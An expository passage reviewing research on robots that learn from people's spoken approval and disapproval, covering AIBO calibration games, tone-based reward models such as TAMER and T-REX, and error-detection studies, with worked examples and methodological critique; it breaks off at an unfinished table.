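The game appeared on a screen because AIBO was bad at handling real objects. If it had failed to pick up a brick and not detected the failure, it would have labelled the user's scolding as approval. After each move, the robot waited until five seconds had passed without speech or touch, or for 15 seconds if the user did not react. It counted everything in that interval as feedback on the move, so it did not have to work out which move the user was reacting to.

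Participants also watched AIBO play Pairs, in which it turned over two cards at a time to find matching pictures, and taught it six spoken commands, such as "sit down". An operator controlled the robot for the commands. These did not involve the screen, so the researchers could check whether the screen changed people's behaviour. Participants used similar expressions with and without it.

The fourth task, Connect Four, worked less well than the others. Two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid, and the first to line up four wins. The value of a move depends on both players' strategies, so participants often couldn't tell whether AIBO had played well. They said little, and spoke tentatively when they did, with comments such as "not really good" or "Is this good?" On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that they always knew which instruction or reward to give at 3.10 on average,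 compared with 3.91 to 4.09 for the other tasks.

Participants also doubted that AIBO was learning from them, rating this at 2.55 for Connect Four and 4.64 for picture matching. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference, because in picture matching AIBO visibly improved and participants were allowed to give it instructions.

Uncertainty about whether a move is good is a serious problem for this kind of calibration, because the program labels the participant's response according to the game. If AIBO makes a poor move that looks clever and the participant says "good!", the program stores a cheerful "good!" as an example of disapproval.

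Instructions can cause the same kind of error. When the robot in the brick study failed to follow "Put the red stone on the yellow field", people switched to directions such as "go forward" and "stop". A robot that ignored these directions but still reached the yellow field would expect praise and might be scolded. Austermann therefore recommends that, if users can give instructions, tasks should have either a single step or only one possible order of steps.

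### Sorting a user's tones into patterns

The program divided speech into 32-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 16 milliseconds. It described each frame by 14 numbers: pitch, energy, the change in each since the previous frame, and the share of the energy in each of ten frequency bands.

It measured pitch with a method called YIN, which shifts a copy of the signal along the original and looks for the shift τ at which the two differ least:

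d(τ) = (s₁ − s₁₊τ)² + (s₂ − s₂₊τ)² + … + (s_W − s_W₊τ)²

Each s is a sample, and W is the number of samples compared. A voice at 200 hertz repeats every 5 milliseconds, so d is close to zero at a shift of 5 milliseconds. It is also close to zero at 10 milliseconds, which would give a wrong pitch of 100 hertz. YIN avoids this error by stopping at the first minimum below a threshold.

The program grouped each user's utterances by similarity, because it had no list of the tones a person might use. It described each utterance by the average, minimum, maximum, range and standard deviation of its pitch and energy, and by the average change between neighbouring frames. It then rescaled these measurements so that those with large values wouldn't dominate the comparison.

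The sorting method, k-means clustering, begins by assigning the utterances at random to k groups. It calculates the centre of each group, moves every utterance to the group with the nearest centre, and repeats these steps until the centres stop moving. The program tried every k from two to ten and kept the grouping whose centres were farthest apart relative to the distances within groups. This gave an average of about 4.5 prosodic patterns per person.

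The clustering does not depend on what the speaker meant. If someone's voice is loud and high-pitched both when delighted and when angry, the program may group the two together and then be unable to tell them apart by tone.

Each group then trained a hidden Markov model, which represents an utterance as a path through a series of states. The model has a probability for each move between states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the measurements it produces. It is called "hidden" because the program observes the measurements but not the states.

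Take a simplified model of a falling tone with two states. The first produces a high-pitched frame with probability 0.9 and a low one with probability 0.1. The second produces a high frame with probability 0.2 and a low one with probability 0.8. The model starts in the first state. After each frame it stays there with probability 0.7 or moves to the second state with probability 0.3, and once in the second state it stays with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends. For the frames high, high, low, low, the most probable path spends two frames in each state:

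0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.076

For the sequence low, low, high, high, the best path stays in the first state throughout and has a probability of 0.0028. The two utterances have the same average pitch, but the model fits the falling one about 27 times better. The program recognises a new utterance by finding the model that fits it best.

This lets a hidden Markov model capture the shape of a melody, which Kismet's averages could not. But the groups come from summary numbers, so a rising phrase and a falling one with similar summaries can end up in the same group and train the same model.

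### Linking a pattern to approval

The program still had to learn which patterns meant approval. It used the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a model from 1972 of how animals come to associate one event with another, such as a bell with food. For each pattern A that occurs in a reaction, the rule changes its strength of association V_A by

ΔV_A = αβ (λ − V_all)

The learning rates α and β set the size of the change, and V_all is the combined strength of everything in the reaction. For associations with approval, λ is 1 after a good move and 0 after a bad one. The program keeps separate strengths for disapproval, with the values of λ swapped.

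Suppose αβ is 0.3 and every strength starts at zero. After a good move, the user speaks in a bright tone. After another good move, she uses the same tone and pats the robot's head. Then the robot makes a bad move, but she mistakes it for a good one and uses the bright tone again.

| Robot's move | User's reaction | Tone and approval | Pat and approval | Tone and disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
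| Good | bright tone | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | bright tone and pat | 0.510 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Bad | bright tone | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.300 |

In the second update, V_all is 0.3, so the tone and the pat each gain 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. The pat would have gained 0.3 on its own, but the tone already partly predicted approval. Psychologists call this blocking. In the third update, the tone loses 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153 of its association with approval and gains 0.3 with disapproval. After one misjudged move, the tone's association with approval (0.357) is only slightly stronger than its association with disapproval (0.3), despite two correct updates. A lower learning rate would reduce the effect of such mistakes, but the robot would need more moves to learn.

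Blocking lets the program rely on each user's most reliable signals. But if an owner always pats the robot when she approves, the program may learn little about her tone and so have trouble recognizing her praise from across the room.

The program compared each utterance with its models of earlier utterances and created a new model if none fitted well, ending up with about 25 models per person. It also recorded which touch sensor the person had pressed and for how long. The absence of speech or touch counted as a signal too, since many participants touched AIBO only to praise it. To classify a reaction, the program added up the strengths of everything it had recognised, separately for approval and disapproval, and chose the one with the higher total.

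### Tone, words and touch compared

Five women and five men took part, all Japanese speakers aged 23 to 47. Together they produced about 5.5 hours of recordings, or 33 minutes each. Austermann and Yamada divided each person's data into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it once on every part.

| Signals used | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between users |
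|---|---|---|
| Words | 83.53% | 8.30 |
| Prosody | 84.27% | 8.57 |
| Touch | 88.17% | 11.77 |
| All three | 95.97% | 3.30 |

A program that always answered "approval" would have scored about 55%. Prosody alone did far better, and about as well as words. It didn't need speaker normalisation because each recogniser dealt with only one voice.

The 84.27% accuracy is per move, not per utterance. Participants usually gave several reactions to each move (3.43 on average), and the program combined them. Combining reactions corrects some individual errors, as the vote among Nico's three stored examples does, so a robot that had to judge a single "no" might do noticeably worse.

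As with Nico, part of the accuracy could come from recognising familiar words. A person's favourite expression made up 56% of their spoken feedback on average, and the ten frequency bands would help distinguish vowels.

Differences between users affect how long a robot takes to learn. In the earlier example of choosing between two waves, a robot relying on prosody would need almost twice as many trials with a user one standard deviation below average as with an average user. Using all three signals would roughly halve the number of trials needed with an average user.

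The program had no neutral class, so every error mistook approval for disapproval or the reverse. With all three signals, it misclassified about 4.1% of approvals and 3.9% of disapprovals. A neutral class was less necessary in the games than it would be in a home, because the robot listened for feedback only after its own moves.

Words and touch accounted for most of the gain from combining signals. Austermann reports that these two alone reached 90.33%. Adding prosody, along with a method that used the expected reaction to choose which models to retrain, raised this to 95.97%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Without that method the three signals reached 93.95%, so prosody seems to have added about 3.6 percentage points. Three of the ten participants already had perfect scores without prosody, and it mainly helped those whose words and touch were hardest to interpret.

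Tone was potentially most useful when the words didn't express a judgement. Some participants repeated their last command more sternly after a mistake, and saying the robot's name could mean either approval or disapproval depending on the tone.

### A test on the same sessions

The training and test data came from the same sessions, with the same microphone clipped to the participant's clothes. If a participant was tired or in a good mood that day, this affected both sets. The 95.97% therefore measures how well the program generalises to other reactions from the same half hour, which is easier than recognising reactions in the owner's voice a week later.

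The program also worked offline, analysing the recordings afterwards. Austermann and Yamada consider the accuracy sufficient for teaching a robot by reinforcement learning, but AIBO did not use the classifications to learn a task. The clustering needed a complete set of recordings, so the program could not yet update its patterns during a conversation.

A later study suggests that feedback can change even within a session. Sixteen employees of the Honda Research Institute in Japan gave household commands to either AIBO or a humanoid robot in a living room shown on a screen. The share of negative feedback to the humanoid that included an explanation, such as "That is not a toy car, it is a ball," rose from 27% in the first five minutes to 75% in the last five. The trend was only marginally significant and concerns words rather than tone, but a robot calibrated on the first few minutes would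 have had few examples of such explanations.

Calibration may not transfer well between robots either. Five of the six people who worked with AIBO used touch as feedback, but only one of the ten who worked with the humanoid did. People also tended to say "thank you" to the humanoid but to comment on AIBO's performance, with phrases such as "well done".

### Fixed rewards for words

A robot doesn't need to be calibrated to its owner's tone if it ignores tone. In *Dynamic Reward Shaping*, Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010) trained a robot by voice but gave each word a fixed reward, however the trainer said it. Fixed rewards can still express degrees of approval or disapproval, for example if "terrible" is worth −1 and "no" is worth −0.2. The AIBO program reported only approval or disapproval, not how strong it was.

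A fixed list of expressions would handle the scolding in the AIBO recordings better than the praise. For eight of the ten participants, the most common negative expression was *chigau* ("wrong"), so a short list would catch much of their scolding. Praise varied far more. No positive expression was among the six favourites of all ten people, and on average each person shared their favourite with only one other. One participant used 30 different expressions of praise.

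The owner could learn the robot's list instead, but the men in the brick study often didn't stick to expressions they had chosen themselves minutes earlier. A fixed list would also give no reward for a command repeated in a stern voice, and it would treat the quiet "no" about the cup in the sink the same as the sharp "no" about the cup over the laptop.

### Adapting to a new voice from a few examples

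Half an hour of games with every member of a household is a lot of time to ask of users. Recent research on recognising emotion in speech tries to adapt to a new speaker with far fewer examples. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) describes a system that animates digital characters' faces from recorded speech. Its developers found that adding more speakers to the training data helped much more than adding more recordings of each speaker, but emotion recognition was still inconsistent across real users.

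They offer two remedies. One is to fine-tune the recogniser on one to three labelled utterances of each emotion from the new speaker, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes on a modern graphics processor. The other is to give the recogniser a single neutral utterance as a reference for judging the speaker's other speech. Both methods improved on the general model, and fine-tuning worked better.

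*Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) avoids retraining for each speaker. It gives a speech-language model (a language model that also accepts audio) a few of the new speaker's utterances with their emotion labels, followed by the utterance to classify. The model was trained beforehand on many tasks of this form. This method could suit a household robot, which could replace old examples with recent ones without retraining.

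Both methods recognise emotions rather than approval of an action, and both need someone to supply the labels. AIBO's games could supply them instead. Three examples each of approval and disapproval would take only six moves by the robot. But wrong labels would matter more with so few examples. If the user misjudged 2% of moves, the chance of at least one wrong label among the six would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. If she misjudged 10%, as might happen in a game like Connect Four, the chance would be 47%.

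*Meta-PerSER* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also adapts a recogniser from a few examples, but adapts it to the listener who labels the emotion instead of the speaker. Two listeners may disagree about whether the same voice sounds annoyed. A calibration game avoids that disagreement because the label depends on the robot's move, not on anyone's impression of the voice.

### The same voice on another day

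A few examples from Monday may not show how the owner sounds on Friday, when she has a cold. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) sets out a way to measure such changes for a related problem, recognising who is speaking. It compares two sets of recordings, one made up to three days after a person registers their voice and the other 30 to 100 days after. Separate comparisons cover different times of day and surroundings, and speakers who are sleepy, hoarse, eating or exercising.

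The same design could test how well a robot recognizes approval and disapproval. Researchers could calibrate the robot with games on one day, then repeat the games three days and two months later without retraining it. The results could differ from those for identity, because hoarseness might lower an owner's voice enough to make her praise resemble scolding, yet leave her easy to identify.

Training on more people may not solve the problem. *VoxKnesset* (2026), a study of Hebrew speakers recorded over many years, found that speech models' numerical representations of a voice drift as the speaker ages. Models trained to estimate age by comparing different people could not track ageing in one person. Their estimates of the change levelled off at one or two years, however much time had passed. A model trained on pairs of recordings of the same speaker did better. Ageing changes a voice far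 more slowly than a cold or a bad mood does, but if the same holds for tone, a robot would need recordings of the same people on different days to learn how their praise varies.

The AIBO program also learned associations between signals that occurred together. If the owner said a familiar "good" in an unfamiliar tone, the tone could acquire some of the word's association with approval. Austermann saw this as a way for the robot to keep learning from its owner during ordinary use, after the games ended. But the method depends on the familiar signal having its usual meaning. An owner who often says "good" sarcastically would gradually teach the robot that her sarcastic tone means praise, and without a game to supply the correct label, the robot could not detect the mistake.

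## "Yes" and "no": whether tone adds information to the word

AIBO's users chose their own words, so a program that seemed to recognise their tone may partly have recognised their favourite phrases. Knierim and colleagues limited teachers to "yes" and "no" and examined whether tone gave a learner any information beyond the word itself. The word gives the sign of the judgement, +1 or −1, and tone could show how strong the judgement is, for example by distinguishing a "no" about a wrong turn from a "no" about a bomb.

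### Fourteen teachers and a hidden partner

The 28 participants, mostly students, worked in pairs. One person in each pair taught an agent on a computer screen, and the other secretly controlled it with the arrow keys. The agent had to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs, moving one square every 1.25 seconds. The teacher saw the whole game, but the hidden partner saw only an empty grid and had to work out from the teacher's voice where to go. If the partner pressed no key during a step, the agent moved at random. Each pair played a practice round and then three rounds for analysis.

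Knierim and colleagues used a human learner because they couldn't design a program that responded to tone until they knew how teachers used tone, and teachers might not use it with a program that didn't respond to it. In early trials with an agent that followed a fixed route, teachers did seem to suppress their tone.

Each teacher first read a paragraph aloud to provide a baseline. The researchers told the teachers that the agent would listen to how they spoke, and asked them to say "yes" and "no" as they would to a two-year-old. They measured five features of each word: duration, repetition (as in "no, no, no"), pitch, energy and loudness.

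### Louder for "no"

Energy and loudness differed significantly between "yes" and "no" for 13 of the 14 teachers, and pitch differed significantly for seven. Teachers said "no" more loudly, and Knierim and colleagues conclude that people express negative feedback more strongly. Teachers also said "yes" more often than "no" overall, just as Sophie's trainers gave more reward than punishment.

Part of the difference in loudness may come from the words themselves, a possibility that Knierim and colleagues don't discuss. "No" is voiced throughout, while "yes" ends in a hiss that is usually quieter than a vowel. Suppose a teacher's voiced sounds have a loudness of 0.20, her "s" has a loudness of 0.05, and the "s" takes up half of "yes". Her "no" then averages 0.20 and her "yes" 0.125, so "no" is 60% louder although she hasn't raised her voice. The paragraph she read aloud can't correct for this,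 because it gives a single average for her whole voice. To correct for it, she would have to record neutral examples of each word.

Tone adds information when one "no" sounds different from another according to how bad the action was. A constant difference in emphasis between "yes" and "no" doesn't help the learner. If every "no" is 60% louder than every "yes", the learner can only use the loudness to tell which word was said, which it already knows.

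The instruction to speak as if to a two-year-old probably increased the emphasis. Tilson and Förster, in *Toward Real Time Word Based Prosody Recognition*, cite earlier evidence that "no" already tends to stand out in speech to a robot, as measured by a score that multiplies pitch, energy and duration. The 14 teachers show how people can use their voices when asked, but people might not speak that way to a robot vacuum cleaner.

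All five features also depend on software finding where each word begins and ends. Tilson and Förster compared automatic boundaries with ones marked by humans for 141 words from a recording of speech to a robot. The software missed 14.4 of the 48.4 seconds the words occupied and included 15.7 seconds from outside them. Knierim and colleagues used a different service, and a lone "yes" or "no" should be easier to find than a word in the middle of a sentence. But if the software cut off the quiet end of a "yes", the word would seem shorter and louder than it was.

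### Comparing tone with the quality of a move

Knierim and colleagues expected tone to follow the advantage of the agent's action, which by their definition is zero for the best available move and negative for any other. They gave each measurement the sign of the word, so a "yes" with a loudness of 0.2 counted as +0.2 and an equally loud "no" as −0.2. Then they calculated a rank correlation for each teacher. The correlation is +1 if two quantities always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

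The correlation for loudness and energy was significant for three of the 14 teachers, with coefficients of 0.15, 0.25 and −0.25. The correlation for pitch was significant for one teacher, at 0.25. Neither duration nor repetition had a significant correlation for any teacher, and none of the correlations was significant across the whole group (p = 0.23 for loudness and energy, 0.51 for pitch).

Even the significant correlations are poor evidence about tone, because the measurement takes its sign from the word. Knierim and colleagues don't raise this objection. A teacher could say everything in a monotone, at a loudness of 0.2, and still produce a correlation. If she judged five best moves and five equally bad ones, and got four of each right, her signed loudness would have a correlation of 0.6 with the advantage.

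The real teachers' coefficients were much lower than that, which suggests their words often didn't match the moves they were paired with. A teacher might say "yes" to keep the agent going on a reasonable detour, or speak a step late. The negative correlation could have a similar cause. Knierim and colleagues take it to mean that the teacher spoke more expressively when praising poor moves and criticising good ones. But if she says "no" as the agent heads away from the nut, and her partner immediately turns the agent round, the analysis may pair her "no" with the correct turn.

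A fairer test would drop the signs and look at each word separately, to see whether a teacher's louder "no"s followed worse moves than her quieter ones.

Mistakes in the game also varied little in size. The agent lost a point for every step, so a step away from the goal left it two points worse off than a step towards it, one for the step itself and one for going back. Leaving aside bombs, walls and any discounting of later points, the advantage is always 0 or −2. A teacher who matched the force of her "no" to the size of the mistake would rarely have had a chance to show it. The analysis also could not detect warmer praise for a clever move than for an obvious one, since the best move always scores zero.

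Teachers whose jobs involved more teaching tended to get their agents to the goal in fewer steps relative to the shortest route (a correlation of −0.68). However, each teacher had a different partner, and the study doesn't connect this skill to tone of voice.

### Adding tone to TAMER

A weak correlation could still be useful to a learner, so Knierim and colleagues trained two versions of TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's feedback on each action. One version received only the words, as +1 or −1. The other also received a tone score, which the researchers computed by normalising pitch, energy and loudness to the teacher's baseline and averaging the three.

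If a "no" is 0.6 standard deviations above the baseline in pitch, 1.5 in energy and 1.2 in loudness, its score is 1.1. Multiplying by the sign of the word would give a reward of −1.1. Energy and loudness measure almost the same thing, so volume counts about twice as much as pitch. Multiplication would also turn a quiet "yes", with a score of −0.5, into a punishment. Knierim and colleagues describe the combination only in words and don't explain how they handled such cases.

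The learner's inputs were the agent's row and column and whether it had picked up the nut, and it had a separate prediction model for each of the four directions. It spread the credit for each word over the last three steps, based on an assumed typical delay of about half a second. With the settings used, if a word arrived 0.3 seconds into a step, 29% of the credit would go to that step, 68% to the one before and 3% to the one before that.

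Knierim and colleagues ran this test offline, on the four sessions with complete logs. The learner updated its predictions from the hidden partner's moves and never chose a move itself. They counted how often its preferred action in each state was optimal. The version with tone did significantly better for three of the four teachers. Its average over all four was also higher, but not significantly.

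This comparison is better designed than the correlations, because both versions received the words. But with only four teachers, the version with tone would come out ahead for at least three of them 31% of the time even if tone made no difference. Because each teacher gave only one session, the significant results for individual teachers can't show that the gain would recur in another lesson.

The gain may also have come from punishing more heavily rather than from reading tone, a possibility Knierim and colleagues don't test. Suppose a teacher responds to a poor move with "yes" twice and "no" once. With words alone, the average reward is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. If "no" is worth −2.5 because she says it more loudly, the average is −0.17, and the learner avoids the move. Setting every "no" to −2.5 would have the same effect without measuring loudness.

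To distinguish between the two explanations, someone could shuffle the tone scores among a teacher's "no"s, do the same separately for her "yes"es, and retrain the learner. If it did just as well, the tone of each individual "yes" or "no" had contributed nothing.

### One player and three Atari games

Knierim and colleagues also tried using tone in learning from demonstration, where a person performs a task and the learner infers the person's goal from a recording. One player played three Atari games for ten minutes each, saying only "yes" and "no". The player was told that the agent could detect the pitch or intensity of these words.

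"No" was again louder than "yes", and average pitch didn't differ between the two. But within each word, pitch was related to the points scored around the time the player spoke:

| Game | Pitch of "yes" and points | Pitch of "no" and points |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 |

A higher-pitched "yes" went with more points and a higher-pitched "no" with fewer. This analysis treats the words separately, so the difference between "yes" and "no" can't create the correlation. It is the best evidence in either study that tone indicates the strength of a judgement. Pitch rose with the strength of both approval and disapproval, as it does with arousal, so pitch alone would not have distinguished them.

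This evidence comes from only one person's voice. Energy and loudness showed no consistent pattern, and checking several features makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. The player was also reacting to their own successes and failures, and a groan at losing a life may sound different from a judgement of someone else's play. Some words came before the event, as guidance, so the researchers counted points from half a second before each word to half a second after it.

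They then used pitch to train a learner called T-REX. It starts with pairs of game snippets in which one is ranked above the other, and trains a neural network to predict a reward for each screen. Adding up these rewards gives a predicted total R for each snippet. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log [ exp(R_better) / (exp(R_worse) + exp(R_better)) ]

If the totals are 2 for the better snippet and 1 for the worse, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the better total to 4 reduces the loss to 0.05. Once the network can predict rewards, a standard reinforcement learning method uses its predictions to learn to play.

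Knierim and colleagues added a second term, the contrastive audio loss, for snippets in which the player spoke. The version of the paper on the website of Akanksha Saran, one of its authors, defines it for two snippets m and n as

sim(m,n) = 1 / (1 + |R_m − R_n|)

t_mn = t₀ + |p_m − p_n|

loss = −w_mn log [ exp(sim(m,n) / t_mn) / Σ_k exp(sim(m,k) / t_mk) ]

Here p is the average pitch of the word, t₀ is a constant that prevents division by very small numbers, and w_mn is a weight. The sum runs over snippets k in the same training batch. The loss falls as the predicted totals for m and n get closer to each other, relative to how close m is to the other snippets. Each snippet's word determines which of two contrasting groups it belongs to, and pitch adjusts how much each similarity counts.

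For example, totals of 3 and 2 have a similarity of 0.5. If t₀ is 0.5 and the rescaled difference in pitch is 0.1, the numerator is exp(0.5 / 0.6), or 2.30. If the difference in pitch is 0.5, the numerator is exp(0.5 / 1.0), or 1.65. The same similarity therefore counts for more when the player said the two words closer in pitch.

The added term uses only the size of the gap between two totals, so it would stay the same if the network reversed the sign of every total. The network therefore has to learn from the ranked pairs that "yes" snippets are the good ones.

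The resulting agents scored as follows, with standard errors:

| Game | T-REX | T-REX with the added term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.0 ± 14.9 | 663.3 ± 121.3 | +60% |
| Seaquest | 679.3 ± 14.3 | 704.0 ± 6.0 | +4% |
| Space Invaders | 1,235.2 ± 102.3 | 1,781.3 ± 127.6 | +44% |

The words alone could account for these gains, because plain T-REX received neither words nor pitch. Knierim and colleagues take the gains as evidence that both are useful, but they don't report a test with t set to the same value for every pair, which would have kept the words and removed the pitch.

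They also trained each agent from three random starting points, or seeds, and reported only the best result. This favours the method whose results vary more. If two methods average 1,000 points, with standard deviations between seeds of 50 and 200, their best-of-three scores will average about 1,042 and 1,169. The gain in Seaquest is doubtful even without this problem, because it is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

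### Teachers talking to a robot arm

Knierim and colleagues warn that feedback limited to two words is less rich than ordinary speech, and that their results may not apply to other tasks or to physical robots. An earlier study by Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, used other tasks and a physical robot. They analysed the speech of 18 students who showed a Sawyer robot arm how to open a box and cut up a wooden banana. The students demonstrated each task once by guiding the robot's arm and once with their own hands. The researchers told half of them to narrate what they were doing, while the rest knew only that the robot could hear them.

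The narrators spoke for 76% of the time and the others for 37%. An annotator marked frustration in about 2% of the narrators' demonstration time and in none of the other group's. Surprise was almost as rare. The robot did not look or behave like an infant, and these students expressed much less emotion than the people who taught Pleo. People teaching a robot arm in a factory may therefore give it little tone to learn from unless somebody asks them to.

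Saran and colleagues expected more expressive speech during errors, such as dropping an object. When narrators guided the arm, however, their average loudness was about a third lower during errors, and they spoke for 57% of the time instead of 70%. They may have gone quiet to concentrate on a difficult movement. The quieter speech doesn't contradict the louder "no" of the 14 teachers, because the narrators were making the errors themselves and weren't judging the robot. Still, a learner can't assume that raised voices mark mistakes. Frustration was more common during errors, at 15% of the time compared with 1%, although with nine people the difference wasn't significant.

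Saran and colleagues also trained a program to detect errors from one-second stretches of the narrators' speech. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of errors it found. A perfect score is 1. Using pitch, energy, loudness and timing, the program scored 0.56 for the box and 0.55 for the banana, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 for simple guessing strategies.

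With human labels such as "frustration" and "laughter", the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.80. But the annotators could watch the video and assigned these labels while marking the errors, so knowing about an error may have influenced how they heard the voice. The lower scores are a better guide to what a robot could detect by itself. Even those may be too high, because they are the best of three training runs and the training and test samples came from the same people.

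### Sign, strength or neither

The two-word studies can't show whether tone indicates if a judgement is positive or negative, because the word always indicated it. But intonation can sometimes override the word. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated task in which a robot should keep the bottle it has chosen if it hears "Yes!" and switch to another if it hears "Yes?". A learner that counts every "yes" as +1 would treat the doubtful one as praise. None of the five features that Knierim and colleagues measured records whether the pitch rises or falls, so adding them would not reliably correct the mistake. Nie and colleagues' robot succeeded in 81% of trials, but this is an average over seven tasks, most of them about sounds such as alarms and boiling water, so it doesn't show how well the robot understood intonation.

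Tone may indicate how strong the approval or disapproval is, but the evidence is thin. One player's pitch was linked to strength in two games out of three. There was no link across 14 teachers, though their task would have made one hard to find. Better measurements of tone might help. Qian, Figueroa and Skantze (2025), in *Representation of perceived prosodic similarity of conversational feedback*, asked listeners to compare recordings of the same short response, such as "yeah" or "okay". Representations that a neural network had learned from speech matched the listeners' judgements better than extracted pitch did, especially when the recordings came from one speaker. Average pitch and loudness may therefore miss differences that people can hear.

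Until there is stronger evidence, a learner could take the sign of the reward from the word and use tone only to adjust its size, say between half and one and a half times the usual value. A misread tone then couldn't turn a scolding into praise, although a doubtful "yes?" would still count as approval. To test whether even this limited use of tone is worthwhile, researchers could repeat the grid game with mistakes that cost 2, 10 or 50 points, record neutral examples of both words beforehand, and check whether the three kinds of "no" sound different when teachers say them.

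## Unprompted reactions to robots: how much the voice adds to face, gesture and words

The teachers in Knierim and colleagues' study knew that the agent would listen to how they spoke. Most people who deal with a robot at work or in a museum aren't trying to teach it anything, but they may still groan when it makes a mistake. A robot that recognised these reactions would get evaluative feedback without asking for it. But people also nod, frown and say what is wrong, so their tone is useful only if it adds something to those signals.

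### Listening to a robot describe a painting

In *Multimodal User Feedback During Adaptive Robot-Human Presentations*, Axelsson and Skantze (2022) recorded 28 people while a robot head told each of them about two paintings. A hidden operator decided whether the robot repeated a line, explained it or moved on. The researchers muted or replaced parts of some of the robot's sentences to provoke negative reactions. If a listener gave no clear reaction within about five seconds, the robot asked for one, so some reactions were prompted.

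The researchers cut the recordings into clips, each with one line from the robot and the listener's response. Three crowdworkers labelled each clip "positive" if the presentation could continue, "negative" if the robot needed to repeat or explain something, and "neutral" if the listener showed no clear reaction. By majority vote, 59% of the clips were positive, 15% negative and 25% neutral. All three agreed on about two-thirds of the clips.

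"Negative" here covers more than disapproval. A listener who says "Sorry, what was that?" needs the line repeated but may be happy with the robot. Axelsson and Skantze first tried labels that separated hearing, understanding and accepting a line, but the crowdworkers agreed with each other too rarely, perhaps because the definitions were too technical.

Other annotators marked each listener's words, gaze, posture, head movements and facial expressions by hand. The only measure of prosody was whether the average pitch was higher in the second half of a stretch of speech than in the first. The last column of this table is calculated from the published percentages and the number of clips of each kind.

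| Signal | In positive clips | In negative clips | In neutral clips | Clips with this signal that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several nods | 62.8% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 3% |
| "Yes" | 41.6% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 2% |
| "Can't hear" | 0.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 98% |
| Frown | 8.5% | 32.4% | 11.2% | 39% |
| Rising pitch | 36.4% | 51.3% | 2.6% | 26% |
| Falling pitch | 31.8% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 20% |

Rising pitch was significantly more common in negative clips than in positive ones. But because there were many more positive clips, 72% of the clips with rising pitch were positive, and a robot that treated every rise as disapproval would usually be wrong.

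Axelsson and Skantze think the rises came largely from questions, as listeners asked the robot to repeat or explain something. They also cite an earlier study in which people drawing a route from a robot's instructions spoke more quietly and with a flatter pitch when they were uncertain. A confused listener may therefore sound quite different when asking for help than when hesitating.

### Taking away one channel at a time

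Axelsson and Skantze trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on every combination of five channels to find out which signals mattered. The F-score is like the F1 used for the robot arm, but covers all three labels.

| Channels | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, head, face, gaze and posture | 86.0% | 0.81 |
| Speech and head | 85.5% | 0.80 |
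| All except speech | 75.7% | 0.67 |
| Speech only | 71.7% | 0.70 |
| Head only | 72.1% | 0.57 |
| Face only | 59.7% | 0.36 |
| None | 59.2% | 0.25 |

Speech clearly adds information, since removing it lowers the F-score by about 0.15. But the speech channel included whether the person spoke at all, whether they said things like "yes" or "can't hear", and the direction of the pitch. The listed words separate positive from negative clips far better than pitch does, so pitch probably contributes much less than 0.15. Axelsson and Skantze have published their annotations, so someone could retrain the program with the words but without the pitch. That still wouldn't test loudness or voice quality, which they didn't measure.

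The 86% is also higher than a robot could achieve on its own, because people had identified every nod and word for the program. Most of the tests used clips from people who also appeared in the training data. When the researchers left one person at a time out of the training data, three of the 28 were especially hard to classify, including one who never spoke. People also varied more in how they showed positive reactions than negative ones. In positive clips, 21 of the 28 used the channels in significantly different proportions from the group, compared with six in negative clips. AIBO's users likewise varied more in their praise than their scolding.

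### "Nice" on the obstacle course

The quadruped study gives a better idea of when tone is needed. Sanoubari and colleagues first tried to match transcripts of 194 spoken commands to the robot's possible movements and found most of the commands ambiguous. The video helped, but it didn't explain the two opposite uses of "nice".

The sound of the word depended on what people wanted the robot to do. To keep it walking, they drew the word out quietly at a nearly level pitch. To stop it, they used two level pitches, as in "uh-oh".

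Both uses of "nice" were instructions. One participant expressed a clearer judgement after the robot finished the course, patting its back and saying "good boy!" The participant spoke at a high pitch, then grew louder and ended the phrase abruptly. This tone was the easiest to interpret, but it was also the least necessary because the words and the pat already expressed approval.

The researchers knew what was happening in the room when they interpreted each "nice", which may have influenced what they heard. They could check this by playing only the audio to people who hadn't seen the video and asking them whether the robot should continue or stop.

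### Competitions to detect a robot's mistakes

Since 2024, a series of competitions called ERR@HRI has tested whether programs can detect a robot's failures from people's reactions. The organisers give every team the same data and score the entries on people whose labels the teams haven't seen.

Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, used recordings of a robotic coach that led 23 employees through positive-psychology exercises over four weeks. The recordings covered 89 sessions and about 700 minutes. Teams received measurements of facial expression, body pose and sound, including pitch and loudness, but no transcript. They had to detect robot mistakes, such as interrupting or not answering; awkwardness, when the person looked confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable; and "ruptures", meaning either one.

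Three teams submitted results. Pramanick and Rossi (*PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024*, 2024) came third with a neural network that processed the face, pose and sound separately before combining them. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (*Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data*, 2024) entered several models for each task. The table shows accuracy followed by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The first row is calculated from the share of time given each label.

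| Program | Robot mistake | Awkwardness | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
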